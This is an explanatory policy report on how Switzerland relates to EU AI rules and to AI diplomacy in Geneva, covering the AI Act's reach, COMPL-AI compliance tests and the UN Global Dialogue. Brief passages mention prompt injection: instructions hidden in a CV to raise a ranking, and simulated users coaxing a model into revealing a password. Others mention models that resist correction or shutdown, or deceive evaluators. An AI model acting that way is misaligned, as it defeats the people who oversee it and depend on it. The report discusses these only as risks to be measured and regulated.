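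EPFL had an interest in some of the results. Its AI Center organised and partly funded the assembly, and Marcel Salathé, a professor at the center, gave the introductory talk on Swiss AI initiatives. The participants later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, ETH and Apertus as examples. There is no sign that anyone steered them, since the association Demoscan designed and ran the discussions and the participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Still, the proposal would have been more convincing if the organiser had nothing to gain from it.

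The assembly had no formal powers, and it called for a new federal office, whereas the Chancellery prefers to strengthen the existing network. The assembly's organisers can formally submit its proposals in the 2027 consultation, and the government would then have to consider them along with comments from cantons and business federations.

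## How do EU AI rules reach Switzerland, and can Switzerland influence them?

The EU's AI Act binds Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU, and some whose only link to the EU is that people there use their systems' output. Switzerland had no vote on the Act, but it votes on the European standards that spell out parts of it, and researchers and NGOs based in Switzerland could comment on the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The best-documented Swiss contribution is COMPL-AI, a set of tests that ETH Zurich built with partners. The European Commission welcomed it, but that doesn't show that any EU body has used it.

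### Which Swiss companies does the Act cover?

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. It also applies to providers and users outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. A Swiss insurer that runs a model in Zurich and sends the resulting risk scores to its branch in Milan would fall under the Act, even though no software crosses the border. The Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH) advises always keeping the Act's reach beyond the EU in mind, even though Switzerland is writing its own rules.

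The EU AI Act exempts military uses, most testing before release, and systems built solely for scientific research. Florian Tramèr's group at ETH can therefore attack a model in the laboratory without having to comply with the Act.

Providers outside the EU that sell high-risk systems there must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that acts for them under a written mandate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22* requires the representative to check that the provider has assessed the system and drawn up the documents, keep those documents for ten years, and give authorities information and logs on request. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the mandate and tell the authorities why. EU regulators can hardly inspect an office in Zurich, so the requirement gives them someone in the EU to deal with.

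Friedl (2025) points out that representatives risk fines themselves, so they have a reason to take the job seriously. A provider that does not appoint a representative faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and authorities can restrict or ban its product. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000.

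### A Zurich firm and its first German client

Suppose a Zurich firm sells software that ranks job applicants based on their applications. If it sells only to Swiss employers filling jobs in Switzerland, the Act mostly doesn't apply. But about 400,000 people commute to work in Switzerland from neighbouring countries, and it is unclear whether the Act applies when the software ranks applicants who live in the EU. The law firm Faegre Drinker warns in *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace* that a British or American company may fall under the Act if it uses such a tool to assess candidates based in the EU. On that reading, the Act might also cover a Basel hospital that ranks applicants living in Germany. One could reply that a recruiter who reads the ranking in Basel uses it in Switzerland.

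The doubt disappears when the firm signs up a client in Munich. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, it has to do the following:

1. It classifies the tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, includes software to "analyse and filter job applications". In European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, ranking tools count as high-risk even if recruiters can overrule them, since the ranking still strongly influences who gets an interview. Software that only schedules interviews or files CVs in a database is exempt.
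2. It brings the tool up to standard. The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The firm would have to check whether the tool marks women down, and also whether an applicant can move up the list by hiding instructions in a CV.
3. It assesses whether the tool conforms. For recruitment software, the firm does this itself.
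4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.
5. It appoints its representative in the EU.

This would be a lot of work for a firm with ten employees, but the firm would not have to move to Germany. It would probably build one version for both countries, because maintaining a separate Swiss version with fewer safeguards would cost extra. Swiss applicants would then also benefit from the EU law, even though the Swiss parliament never debated it.

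### The timetable since July 2026

The EU has postponed most of these duties. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it did so because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
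| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the 2024 Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

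Because of a grace period, a system's obligations depend on when it is first sold in the EU. If the Zurich firm delivers its first copy to Munich in November 2027, it can keep selling that version in the EU without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. If it delivers the first copy in January 2028, it must comply from the start. Earlier sales in Switzerland don't count. The rule gives companies a reason to rush to sell before the deadline and then leave the design alone, although software companies can rarely go long without changing theirs. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were first sold before the deadline.

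The EU's new ban on sexual images has roughly the same scope as Raphaël Mahaim's motion on deepfakes in the Swiss parliament. The ban applies to systems made to produce such images and to those that foreseeably produce them because the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. Swiss providers with customers in the EU have had to comply with it since this week, whatever the Council of States decides about the motion.

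The postponement doesn't affect the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are the part most relevant to frontier AI. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and only the Commission supervises them. The rules apply to Apertus if its developers offer it in the EU. Because the model is open, they don't need an EU representative unless it is classed as posing a systemic risk. Its training used about two-thirds of the computation at which the Act presumes such a risk.

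### What happened to medical devices in 2021

For physical products, the problem is more who may confirm that a product meets the rules than the rules themselves. The mutual recognition agreement has chapters on 20 product sectors, from machinery to toys, and the EU accepts Swiss certificates only while the relevant chapter is up to date.

On 26 May 2021 the EU's new regulation on medical devices took full effect. The same day, the Federal Council broke off talks on a general framework agreement, and the EU did not update the medical devices chapter of its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland. Switzerland became a "third country" for these products. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels, and the EU stopped recognising certificates from the Swiss testing body. Swiss Medtech, the industry's lobby group, estimated the cost at CHF 114 million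 initially and CHF 75 million a year after that. The burden fell hardest on small companies with no subsidiary in the EU.

Switzerland had to keep accepting devices with EU certificates because its hospitals needed them. It only required foreign manufacturers to name a representative in Switzerland.

The same could happen with AI in products. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component, such as software that decides when an infusion pump must stop, in certain products that need an outside check. Only bodies designated under the Act may carry out that check. The Zurich law firm Pestalozzi reports in *Switzerland Sets Its Course On AI Legislation* (2025) the justice department's view that exporters of high-risk AI will need an assessment within the EU, because the agreement "remains blocked for political reasons".

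That overstates the problem for software such as the recruitment tool, whose maker assesses it without any outside body. Among the high-risk uses that aren't tied to a product, the omnibus lists only biometric systems for checks by designated bodies. The blockage therefore mainly threatens manufacturers of physical products, which make up a large part of Swiss exports.

The omnibus took machinery out of the main high-risk regime and required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. The AI requirements are to apply by August 2028. Swiss machine builders will therefore face AI rules as part of ordinary product law, and whether the EU accepts Swiss certificates will depend on an up-to-date machinery chapter.

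### What the pending treaties would change

The package of agreements now before parliament would update the mutual recognition agreement and keep it current. In the sectors covered, Switzerland would adopt relevant EU law as it changes (dynamic alignment). Swiss officials would help prepare that law but would not vote on it. Parliament and voters could still reject a particular change, but the EU could then take proportionate countermeasures, and an arbitration panel would decide whether they went too far. The EU could no longer let a chapter lapse to put pressure on Switzerland in an unrelated dispute, a protection that Swiss industry wants more than anything else in the deal.

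The AI Act would not automatically become Swiss law. Adding a chapter on AI to the agreement would presumably require Swiss rules equivalent to the Act, and the Federal Council decided in February 2025 not to write them. AI requirements in EU product law, such as those for machinery, could still reach Switzerland through the sectors the agreement already covers.

None of this is close to taking effect. The package changes 32 federal laws and adds three, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches consultation process for EU treaty*. Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026) reports that the Council of States backed it in principle by 29 votes to 15 in September 2026. But the council also toughened the provisions on referendums and immigration.

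The proposed change to the referendum may matter most. The Council of States wants the package to require a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters (Blunschi, 2026, *Ständerat bleibt bei Bilateralen III auf Kurs*). This would give small, conservative cantons a large influence on the result. In 1992, only 50.3% of voters rejected joining the European Economic Area, but the no side won 16 of the 23 cantonal votes. Two committees of the National Council now disagree about how to put the agreements to a vote (Le News, 2026, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*). A national vote is unlikely before 2027, and Swiss companies have to plan for the possibility that the package fails.

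### A vote on standards

Switzerland has a formal vote only in the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, to which the EU leaves technical details of the AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, for example, but does not specify how to measure robustness. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, not EU bodies, and their members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Britain and Turkey. The Swiss Association for Standardization belongs to CEN, and the electrical engineering association Electrosuisse belongs to CENELEC.

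A joint committee of the two organisations drafts the AI standards. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume the company meets the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. Few companies will want to prove compliance another way, so the people who write the standard largely decide what the law requires in practice.

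Switzerland's vote has little influence because the final ballot gives large countries more weight. Switzerland can have more influence during drafting, when national members send experts to the working groups. Someone who knows how to test a model against a determined attacker can improve a text that most delegates can't judge. ETH and EPFL have such people, but the work takes years, brings no academic credit and takes time away from research. The committee's drafts and comments circulate mainly among its members, so outsiders can't easily tell which sentences came from a Swiss expert.

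The delay that led to the omnibus has at least kept some of these draft standards open for longer. Another limitation is that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and medical devices, and not for the most capable general-purpose models.

### Comments on the Code of Practice

The rules for the most capable models come from a different process, the drafting of the Code of Practice, which the Commission's AI Office opened in September 2024. Four groups worked on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and companies' internal governance. The experts who led the groups published three drafts, took comments on each, and delivered the final code on 10 July 2025.

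The code's chapter on safety and security is the closest thing in EU law to a detailed rulebook for frontier AI. Companies that sign it promise to assess their models for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also report serious incidents and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

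Switzerland had no seat as a state, and none of the experts worked at a Swiss institution. Anyone in Switzerland who wanted to influence the text, including Pour Demain, could only comment on the drafts, like everyone else. A well-argued comment can persuade a drafter, particularly on a technical point that nobody else has raised.

The two channels are badly matched to Swiss safety research, because Switzerland votes on standards for products that pose fairly ordinary dangers but could only comment on the rules for frontier models. This could change, because the Act lets providers rely on the code only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models replaces it. The omnibus notes that the code has "limited legal effect" and, unlike a standard, gives no presumption of conformity. Swiss experts will have a formal role in the standard when work on it starts, which is probably their best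 chance to influence the rules for frontier models.

### Research ties through Horizon Europe

Because of the political dispute of 2021, the EU also excluded Switzerland from full participation in Horizon Europe, its main research programme. Researchers at ETH and EPFL could no longer lead joint projects or hold the programme's most prestigious grants in Switzerland, so the Swiss government provided replacement funding. In November 2025, the two sides signed an agreement that made Switzerland an associated country retroactively from 1 January 2025. The agreement also covers the Digital Europe Programme, which supports the use of AI and other digital technology.

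Switzerland kept some research ties with the EU even while it was excluded from Horizon Europe. ETH belongs to ELSA, a European network on secure and safe AI that Horizon Europe has funded since 2022. Swiss groups could join such projects as partners if Switzerland covered their costs.

Research funding gives Switzerland no say over EU regulation, but it can bring influence slowly, through personal contacts. Officials in Brussels seek advice from scientists they know from EU projects, and a researcher who coordinates a project meets more of these officials than one who joins as a guest. Association makes such contacts easier, though nobody could trace a clause in the AI Act to them. Switzerland's years of exclusion coincided with the negotiations on the Act, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its adoption in 2024, so Swiss scientists had fewer of these contacts while the text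 could still be changed.

### COMPL-AI turns the Act into tests

The most concrete Swiss contribution is COMPL-AI, which did not require a seat on any committee. It turns the Act's broad requirements into tests that anyone can run on a language model. Its twelve authors came from ETH, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, a Zurich company that sells AI evaluation. Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* describes LatticeFlow AI as an ETH spin-off and says INSAIT was set up in partnership with ETH and EPFL. COMPL-AI's lead authors included Robin Staab and Mark Vero from the Reddit profiling study.

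Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, describe a method with three stages:

1. They collected the Act's requirements under its six ethical principles, such as "technical robustness and safety", and marked whether each applies to high-risk systems, to all general-purpose models or only to those with systemic risk.
2. They translated each legal requirement into something technical. Robustness, for instance, means among other things that a model's answers stay correct when someone rewords a question slightly.
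3. They chose existing benchmarks for each technical requirement and ran them on 12 well-known models.

The suite has about 27 benchmarks, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). One uses yes-or-no questions about a text, with small changes that should flip the answer. Another gives the model a simple rule, such as keeping a password secret, and has a simulated user try to talk it into breaking the rule.

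None of the 12 models met all the requirements. Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models did poorly on diversity and fairness. Guldimann and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to developers' focus on capabilities. Reuters reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average score, 0.89 out of 1, while one of Meta's Llama 2 models scored 0.42 on resisting "prompt hijacking" (similar to prompt injection). All these models are now obsolete, so the method is more useful than the scores.

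A low score didn't mean that a company was breaking the law. The team combined the duties for all categories of AI, so a general chatbot lost points on requirements that would apply to it only if it were part of, say, a recruitment system. Most of the duties did not yet apply. The paper states that COMPL-AI is not an official auditing tool, and *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* adds that LatticeFlow has no legal standing to interpret the Act.

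Some of the most useful findings are about what nobody can yet measure. The Act requires "appropriate" explainability, but there is no accepted tool for explaining a language model's answers and no agreed level that would be appropriate. Existing privacy tests were too simple to give conclusive results. The suite also has no technical test for human agency and oversight, the principle closest to safety researchers' concern about losing control of AI. A model could therefore score very well without anyone having checked whether it accepts correction or resists being switched off.

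### Did EU bodies use it?

LatticeFlow AI (2024) announced the release on 16 October 2024, about a month before the first draft of the Code of Practice, and the paper offers its method as a reference point for the code. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, welcomed it as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements", according to Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI*. LatticeFlow, which sells testing, included the endorsement in its launch announcement, which suggests that the company valued it highly.

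Regnier's statement shows that the Commission knew of COMPL-AI and liked it, but not that the AI Office ran the tests on any model or that the drafters of the code drew on them. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations from signatories but doesn't set a fixed list of benchmarks. Its safety chapter concentrates on weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, whereas much of COMPL-AI deals with fairness, privacy and ordinary reliability. Better evidence of influence would be an AI Office evaluation that cites COMPL-AI, or a European standard that adopts one of its measurements.

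Still, COMPL-AI shows an advantage that a small country outside the EU can have. Regulators had passed a law without knowing how to measure much of what it demanded, and a team with the right skills could offer them an answer within months, without a treaty or vote. The team was also free to publish the unwelcome result that parts of the Act can't be tested with current methods.

### Rules without a vote, or useful freedom?

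Those who see Switzerland as only a rule-taker have the stronger case on trade. Swiss exporters to the EU must follow the AI Act, and the dispute over medical devices showed that the EU can make their position worse without changing its law. They must also follow revisions to the Act, and Switzerland had no vote on either the Act or the omnibus that revised it.

However, a vote would not have given Switzerland much power over the text. Austria, which has about the same population, has 20 of the 720 seats in the European Parliament and around 2% of the EU's population, the measure used in most votes among governments. Austria's ministers also take part in the negotiations, and the lack of that access is probably the greater loss for Switzerland.

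*Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, by the business federation economiesuisse, argues against copying the AI Act into Swiss law because strict or detailed rules could slow innovation and put companies at a disadvantage against those in less regulated countries. The federation would rather regulate particular uses of AI than the technology itself. The EU has since postponed its deadline for high-risk uses by 16 months, which supports the federation's argument. If Switzerland had copied the Act in 2025, it would already have had to amend its version, with the risk of a referendum on each amendment.

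But this freedom mainly helps companies that sell only in Switzerland, such as the Zurich firm before it found a client in Munich, and public authorities that want to try a different approach. Exporters gain little from lighter Swiss rules if they also have to meet the EU's.

Swiss users get much of the EU's protection against severe risks from frontier AI without any Swiss law, because a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU usually sells the same model in Switzerland. But developers owe their documentation and incident reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and no Swiss authority has a right to see them. If a company discovered that its model could help attack a power grid, the AI Office might learn of it well before the Swiss government, even though the Swiss and EU grids are connected. The Swiss government could try to negotiate access to such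 warnings without adopting the AI Act, but it would first have to decide which Swiss authority should receive them.

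## Why is so much AI diplomacy held in Geneva?

Geneva attracts AI diplomacy mainly because so many diplomats and international organisations already work there. About 180 states have permanent missions in the city. In July 2026, Geneva hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which ended with a summary of views and no commitments. Geneva's think tanks therefore have easy access to diplomats, but there is little evidence that hosting talks gives Switzerland influence over what governments agree about AI.

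### Which bodies can make binding rules?

Only states can make binding international law, and they do it mainly by negotiating and ratifying treaties. Some Geneva organisations exist partly to help them do this. Geneva can still produce a treaty on a digital subject, at least a narrow one. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted its first convention on work in the platform economy, according to Fondation pour Genève's *Das Internationale Genf* (2026). Countries that ratify it must protect the basic rights of people who work through digital platforms, where software often assigns the jobs.

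| Body | Powers | Work related to AI |
|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | Adopts conventions that bind the states that ratify them | Platform work |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Hosts talks on binding treaties, for example on radio frequencies; its technical standards are voluntary | A standard for testing general-purpose models |
| ISO and IEC, standards organisations outside the UN | Publish voluntary standards | How organisations should manage AI |
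| UN human rights office | Investigates, reports and advises | Human rights checks in the design of AI products |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Promotes humanitarian law and proposes new rules to states | Autonomous weapons |
| UN Global Dialogue | Brings governments and others together | All non-military AI |

Voluntary standards can still affect the law. Members of the World Trade Organization, which is also in Geneva, have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country that wrote safety rules for imported robots that were very different from those standards might have to justify them in a trade dispute. The agreement covers goods, so it is less clear whether it applies to online chatbots.

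Few people in Geneva expect a general treaty on AI soon. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in July that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

### How the Global Dialogue came about

The idea came from an advisory body appointed by the UN Secretary-General. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Governments took up both proposals that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The advisory body's roughly 40 members included Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich. The body clearly influenced the compact, but outsiders can't tell which ideas were Krause's.

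Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The resolution that followed, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lets the Dialogue meet for two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It excludes military AI, which leaves autonomous weapons to the separate talks in Geneva.

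### What happened in July 2026

The Dialogue held its first meeting on 6 and 7 July. The official summary lists more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a higher total of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

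Two other events overlapped with it. The ITU's AI for Good summit ran from 7 to 10 July. The WSIS Forum, which follows up the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, ran from 6 to 10 July. Together, the three events drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries. Fondation pour Genève compares this total with the 400 people who attended the first AI for Good summit in 2017, which exaggerates the summit's growth because the total covers all three events.

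Before the Dialogue, its organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups ranked safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The difference is understandable, because losing control of AI is a less immediate problem for a government that lacks the computing power to train a model.

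The sessions covered four themes: AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the countries' statements, finds a clear split on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to them, while Japan, Turkey and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. According to the analysis, access to AI was the only recurring subject on which governments could make real commitments. The statements contained few ideas about where countries should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

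The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI can help development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks.
- Poorer countries need more computing power, data and skills.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout an AI system's life.
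- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safety was one of the Dialogue's four themes, but none of these points deals specifically with the most capable models, and a government could accept them all without asking a developer to test anything.

The most practical idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing AI initiatives instead of creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Countries would agree on terms, risk categories and a common way to report incidents. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's records in Kenya, a Swiss authority could then compare the report with its own cases. This would be useful for safety without requiring countries to agree on how strictly to regulate AI. But Chatham House acknowledges that the approach can't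 impose binding limits on the United States or China.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the harms under discussion were already well documented, and that the UN has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to set out clear expectations for frontier companies, including mandatory disclosures and "enforceable red lines". Governments are unlikely to accept this soon, because they can't agree to mention human rights.

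### The scientific panel

The Dialogue's link to the scientific panel may matter more for safety than the speeches. The panel, whose 40 members serve three-year terms, must present a report at each Dialogue. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva meeting, and expects the first full report in 2027.

The report finds that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said at its release that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The report gives every government an assessment of severe risks from a body it helped to set up, which matters most to countries with no AI experts of their own.

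The panel does not tell governments what to do. Its mandate calls for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports, and the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. So if the panel found that no existing test can reliably detect deception, diplomats would still have to decide whether developers should delay a release.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two professors at ETH Zurich. Mennatallah El-Assady, who works on interactive visualisation, appears under Egypt, and the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf under Germany. No member appears under Switzerland, but members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments. Other members work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. They bring knowledge that academics lack but have a stake in the findings. The resolution requires every member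 to disclose conflicts of interest.

### Companies and standards at AI for Good

The companies that build frontier AI have some presence in Geneva. During the AI for Good summit, a new commission met for the first time. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its task is to widen access to AI and build trust, not to write rules. Neither the American nor the Chinese government belongs to it, and critics complained in an open letter that it has no members from civil society or universities.

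The technical workshops may have more lasting effects. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what its supporters call the first international standard for benchmarking general-purpose (or "foundation") models. At the summit, a Chinese state-backed academy launched an international initiative to develop such tests further. The ITU also started a Chinese-led group on AI in robots, and another on verifying the identity of AI agents, with support from Huawei, the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments.

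These choices affect safety, since a dangerous model can pass a standard test that ignores hacking ability. China gained its position at the ITU by sending people to do the work. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on security standards, lamented at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, whereas the Chinese "have organized themselves".

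### Who explains AI to diplomats?

Geneva's diplomats often cover several subjects at once and move to another post after a few years. Several local organisations therefore repeatedly teach them about AI.

Diplo trains diplomats in digital policy. It runs the Geneva Internet Platform, which regularly briefs missions. eTrade for all's *Tech attache briefing* (2026) announced a March 2026 briefing on who does what in AI governance. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, Diplo also holds a monthly lunch on AI and offers an "AI apprenticeship", in which diplomats learn by building AI tools themselves. Building a chatbot and seeing it invent an answer probably helps diplomats ask better questions about reliability.

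The Swiss government founded the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) in 2019 with the canton and city of Geneva. GESDA asks scientists what their fields may achieve in five, ten and 25 years. Forecasting that far ahead is hard for AI, which has repeatedly advanced faster than experts expected. ICT4Peace, which works on the peaceful use of digital technology, does more advocacy. It co-hosted the July launch of the proposed compact on extreme AI risks. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the speakers included Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign to ban landmines.

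The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance concentrates most on severe risks. It started in 2021 with a broad interest in global catastrophes and narrowed its focus to AI in 2023. It has given a three-part briefing series to missions in Geneva, trained diplomats in New York in English and French, and demonstrated what current models can do. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists rogue AI systems and loss of human control among the institute's concerns. This profile, on Diplo's website, largely follows the institute's own description.

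Its work on disasters shows what such an organisation can achieve. In 2022 and 2023 the UN reviewed the Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement on reducing the risk of disasters such as floods and earthquakes. The institute proceeded in three steps:

1. It spoke about the risks of advanced AI at the UN's main conference on disaster risk and at the high-level meeting that concluded the review.
2. It wrote a study for the review on dangers from new technologies, which it describes as the first UN report on existential risk.
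3. It then wrote a report with the UN's disaster risk office on hazards that can escalate, and argued that AI may soon be a main driver of several of them.

The institute's traceable result is two UN publications that treat AI as a possible cause of disaster. That is more than most think tanks can show, because a disaster agency in any country can now cite a UN source when it adds AI to its plans. But the profile includes no example of a government doing so, or of a passage in the review's final declaration that came from the institute.

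The institute's influence on the Global Digital Compact is harder to establish. The UN published a first draft in April 2024, and the institute sent a seven-page response, which SebastianSchmidt (2024) called excellent in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. The institute also commented on later drafts, and in 2025 it recommended how to design the panel and the Dialogue. Both now exist, but the UN's advisory body had also recommended them. The institute's private advice to individual diplomats leaves no public record.

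### Does the host gain influence?

Part of the case for Geneva is Swiss neutrality. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. A delegate who can't enter the United States can still attend a meeting in Switzerland. But neutrality only resolves objections to the venue. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI altogether. The United States did send a senior adviser to the July Dialogue, contrary to some accounts, but it sent no minister.

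Holding events in Geneva also saves small countries money, though less than one might expect. A state with a mission there doesn't have to fly anyone in, and delegates who do travel can attend several events on one trip. However, hotels are expensive, and all three July events ran at the same time on 7 July, so a mission with two diplomats had to miss at least one event that a large delegation could attend.

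Repeated contact is probably the strongest argument for Geneva. A diplomat who has attended a think tank's briefings for two years knows whom to call when a draft mentions "systemic risk". However, this helps Geneva's organisations more than it helps the Swiss government. Diplomats also negotiate on instructions from their capitals, so persuading an ambassador in Geneva may achieve little if nobody at home agrees.

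The UN's shortage of money makes Geneva's position less secure. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15% and moving some jobs from Geneva and New York to cheaper cities. The Dialogue has no budget of its own. Under the resolution, the UN must support it "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations are invited to donate. Switzerland could offer to pay part of the cost, which might keep meetings in Geneva without changing their outcomes.

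New York is already taking over the more important negotiations. An early 2025 draft of the resolution even placed the first annual meeting there, according to a message on an ICANN mailing list. Geneva got that meeting, but the second will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The second meeting's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which the first meeting's co-chairs did not have to do. Diplomats in New York will write this text, which, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

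Governments that want American technology or Chinese help have reasons to attend AI meetings elsewhere that Switzerland can't match. In June 2026, France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, across Lake Geneva. The same month, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI in Washington. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, although Tanner and colleagues report doubts about whether it involves any clear commitments.

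Four countries had more direct influence on the Dialogue than Switzerland, its host. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on its mandate, and El Salvador and Estonia chose its main topics and wrote the summary. Thomas Schneider had a comparable role in the Council of Europe's treaty talks, which he chaired and which took place mostly in Strasbourg. Switzerland would probably gain more from a drafting role in New York than from another conference in Geneva. The Dialogue is due to return to Geneva in 2028 if the General Assembly extends its mandate, which it may decide at the September 2027 review.

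## What could the 2027 Geneva AI summit do about severe AI risks?

The Geneva summit could plausibly produce a common way to report AI incidents and an agreement among some governments and companies on testing. It could also start treaty talks, but probably without the United States. The Swiss government bid for the summit mainly to promote Swiss research and business and to protect Geneva's position. It opposes a motion that would require it to seek a binding agreement on severe risks, but it has left most of the summit's content open.

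### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park and called it the AI Safety Summit. The United States, China and 26 other countries, along with the EU, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. At the smaller Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France shifted the focus from risks to AI's benefits for medicine, farming and the climate. Governments competed to promise investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India called its meeting in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit and made safety one of seven themes.

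The summit series has no charter and no formal way of choosing hosts, so each host has been able to set its own agenda. Switzerland could therefore put severe risks back on the agenda without anyone's permission, but it can't make the other governments follow.

### Why Switzerland wanted the summit

At the Bletchley Park summit, Albert Rösti, the minister who heads DETEC, had already expressed Swiss interest in hosting. In June 2025 DETEC and the foreign ministry made the case for hosting to the Federal Council in internal papers, since made public, titled *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*. The two departments wanted to present Switzerland as a strong place for AI research and innovation, and to encourage small companies and public authorities to use AI more. They also thought Switzerland could act as a bridge between rival powers.

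The departments were worried about Geneva's position, writing that UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy, including AI governance, to New York. Countries in the Gulf and elsewhere in Europe were trying to attract international organisations, and American policy was shrinking the UN's sites. A world summit would strengthen Geneva's claim to be a centre for AI governance, which the departments expected to grow.

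The departments said little about severe risks in this argument. They wanted global rules to control AI's risks appropriately, but the harms they described were discrimination, opaque decisions, misuse of sensitive data and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. They described security risks as the concern of the Bletchley summit.

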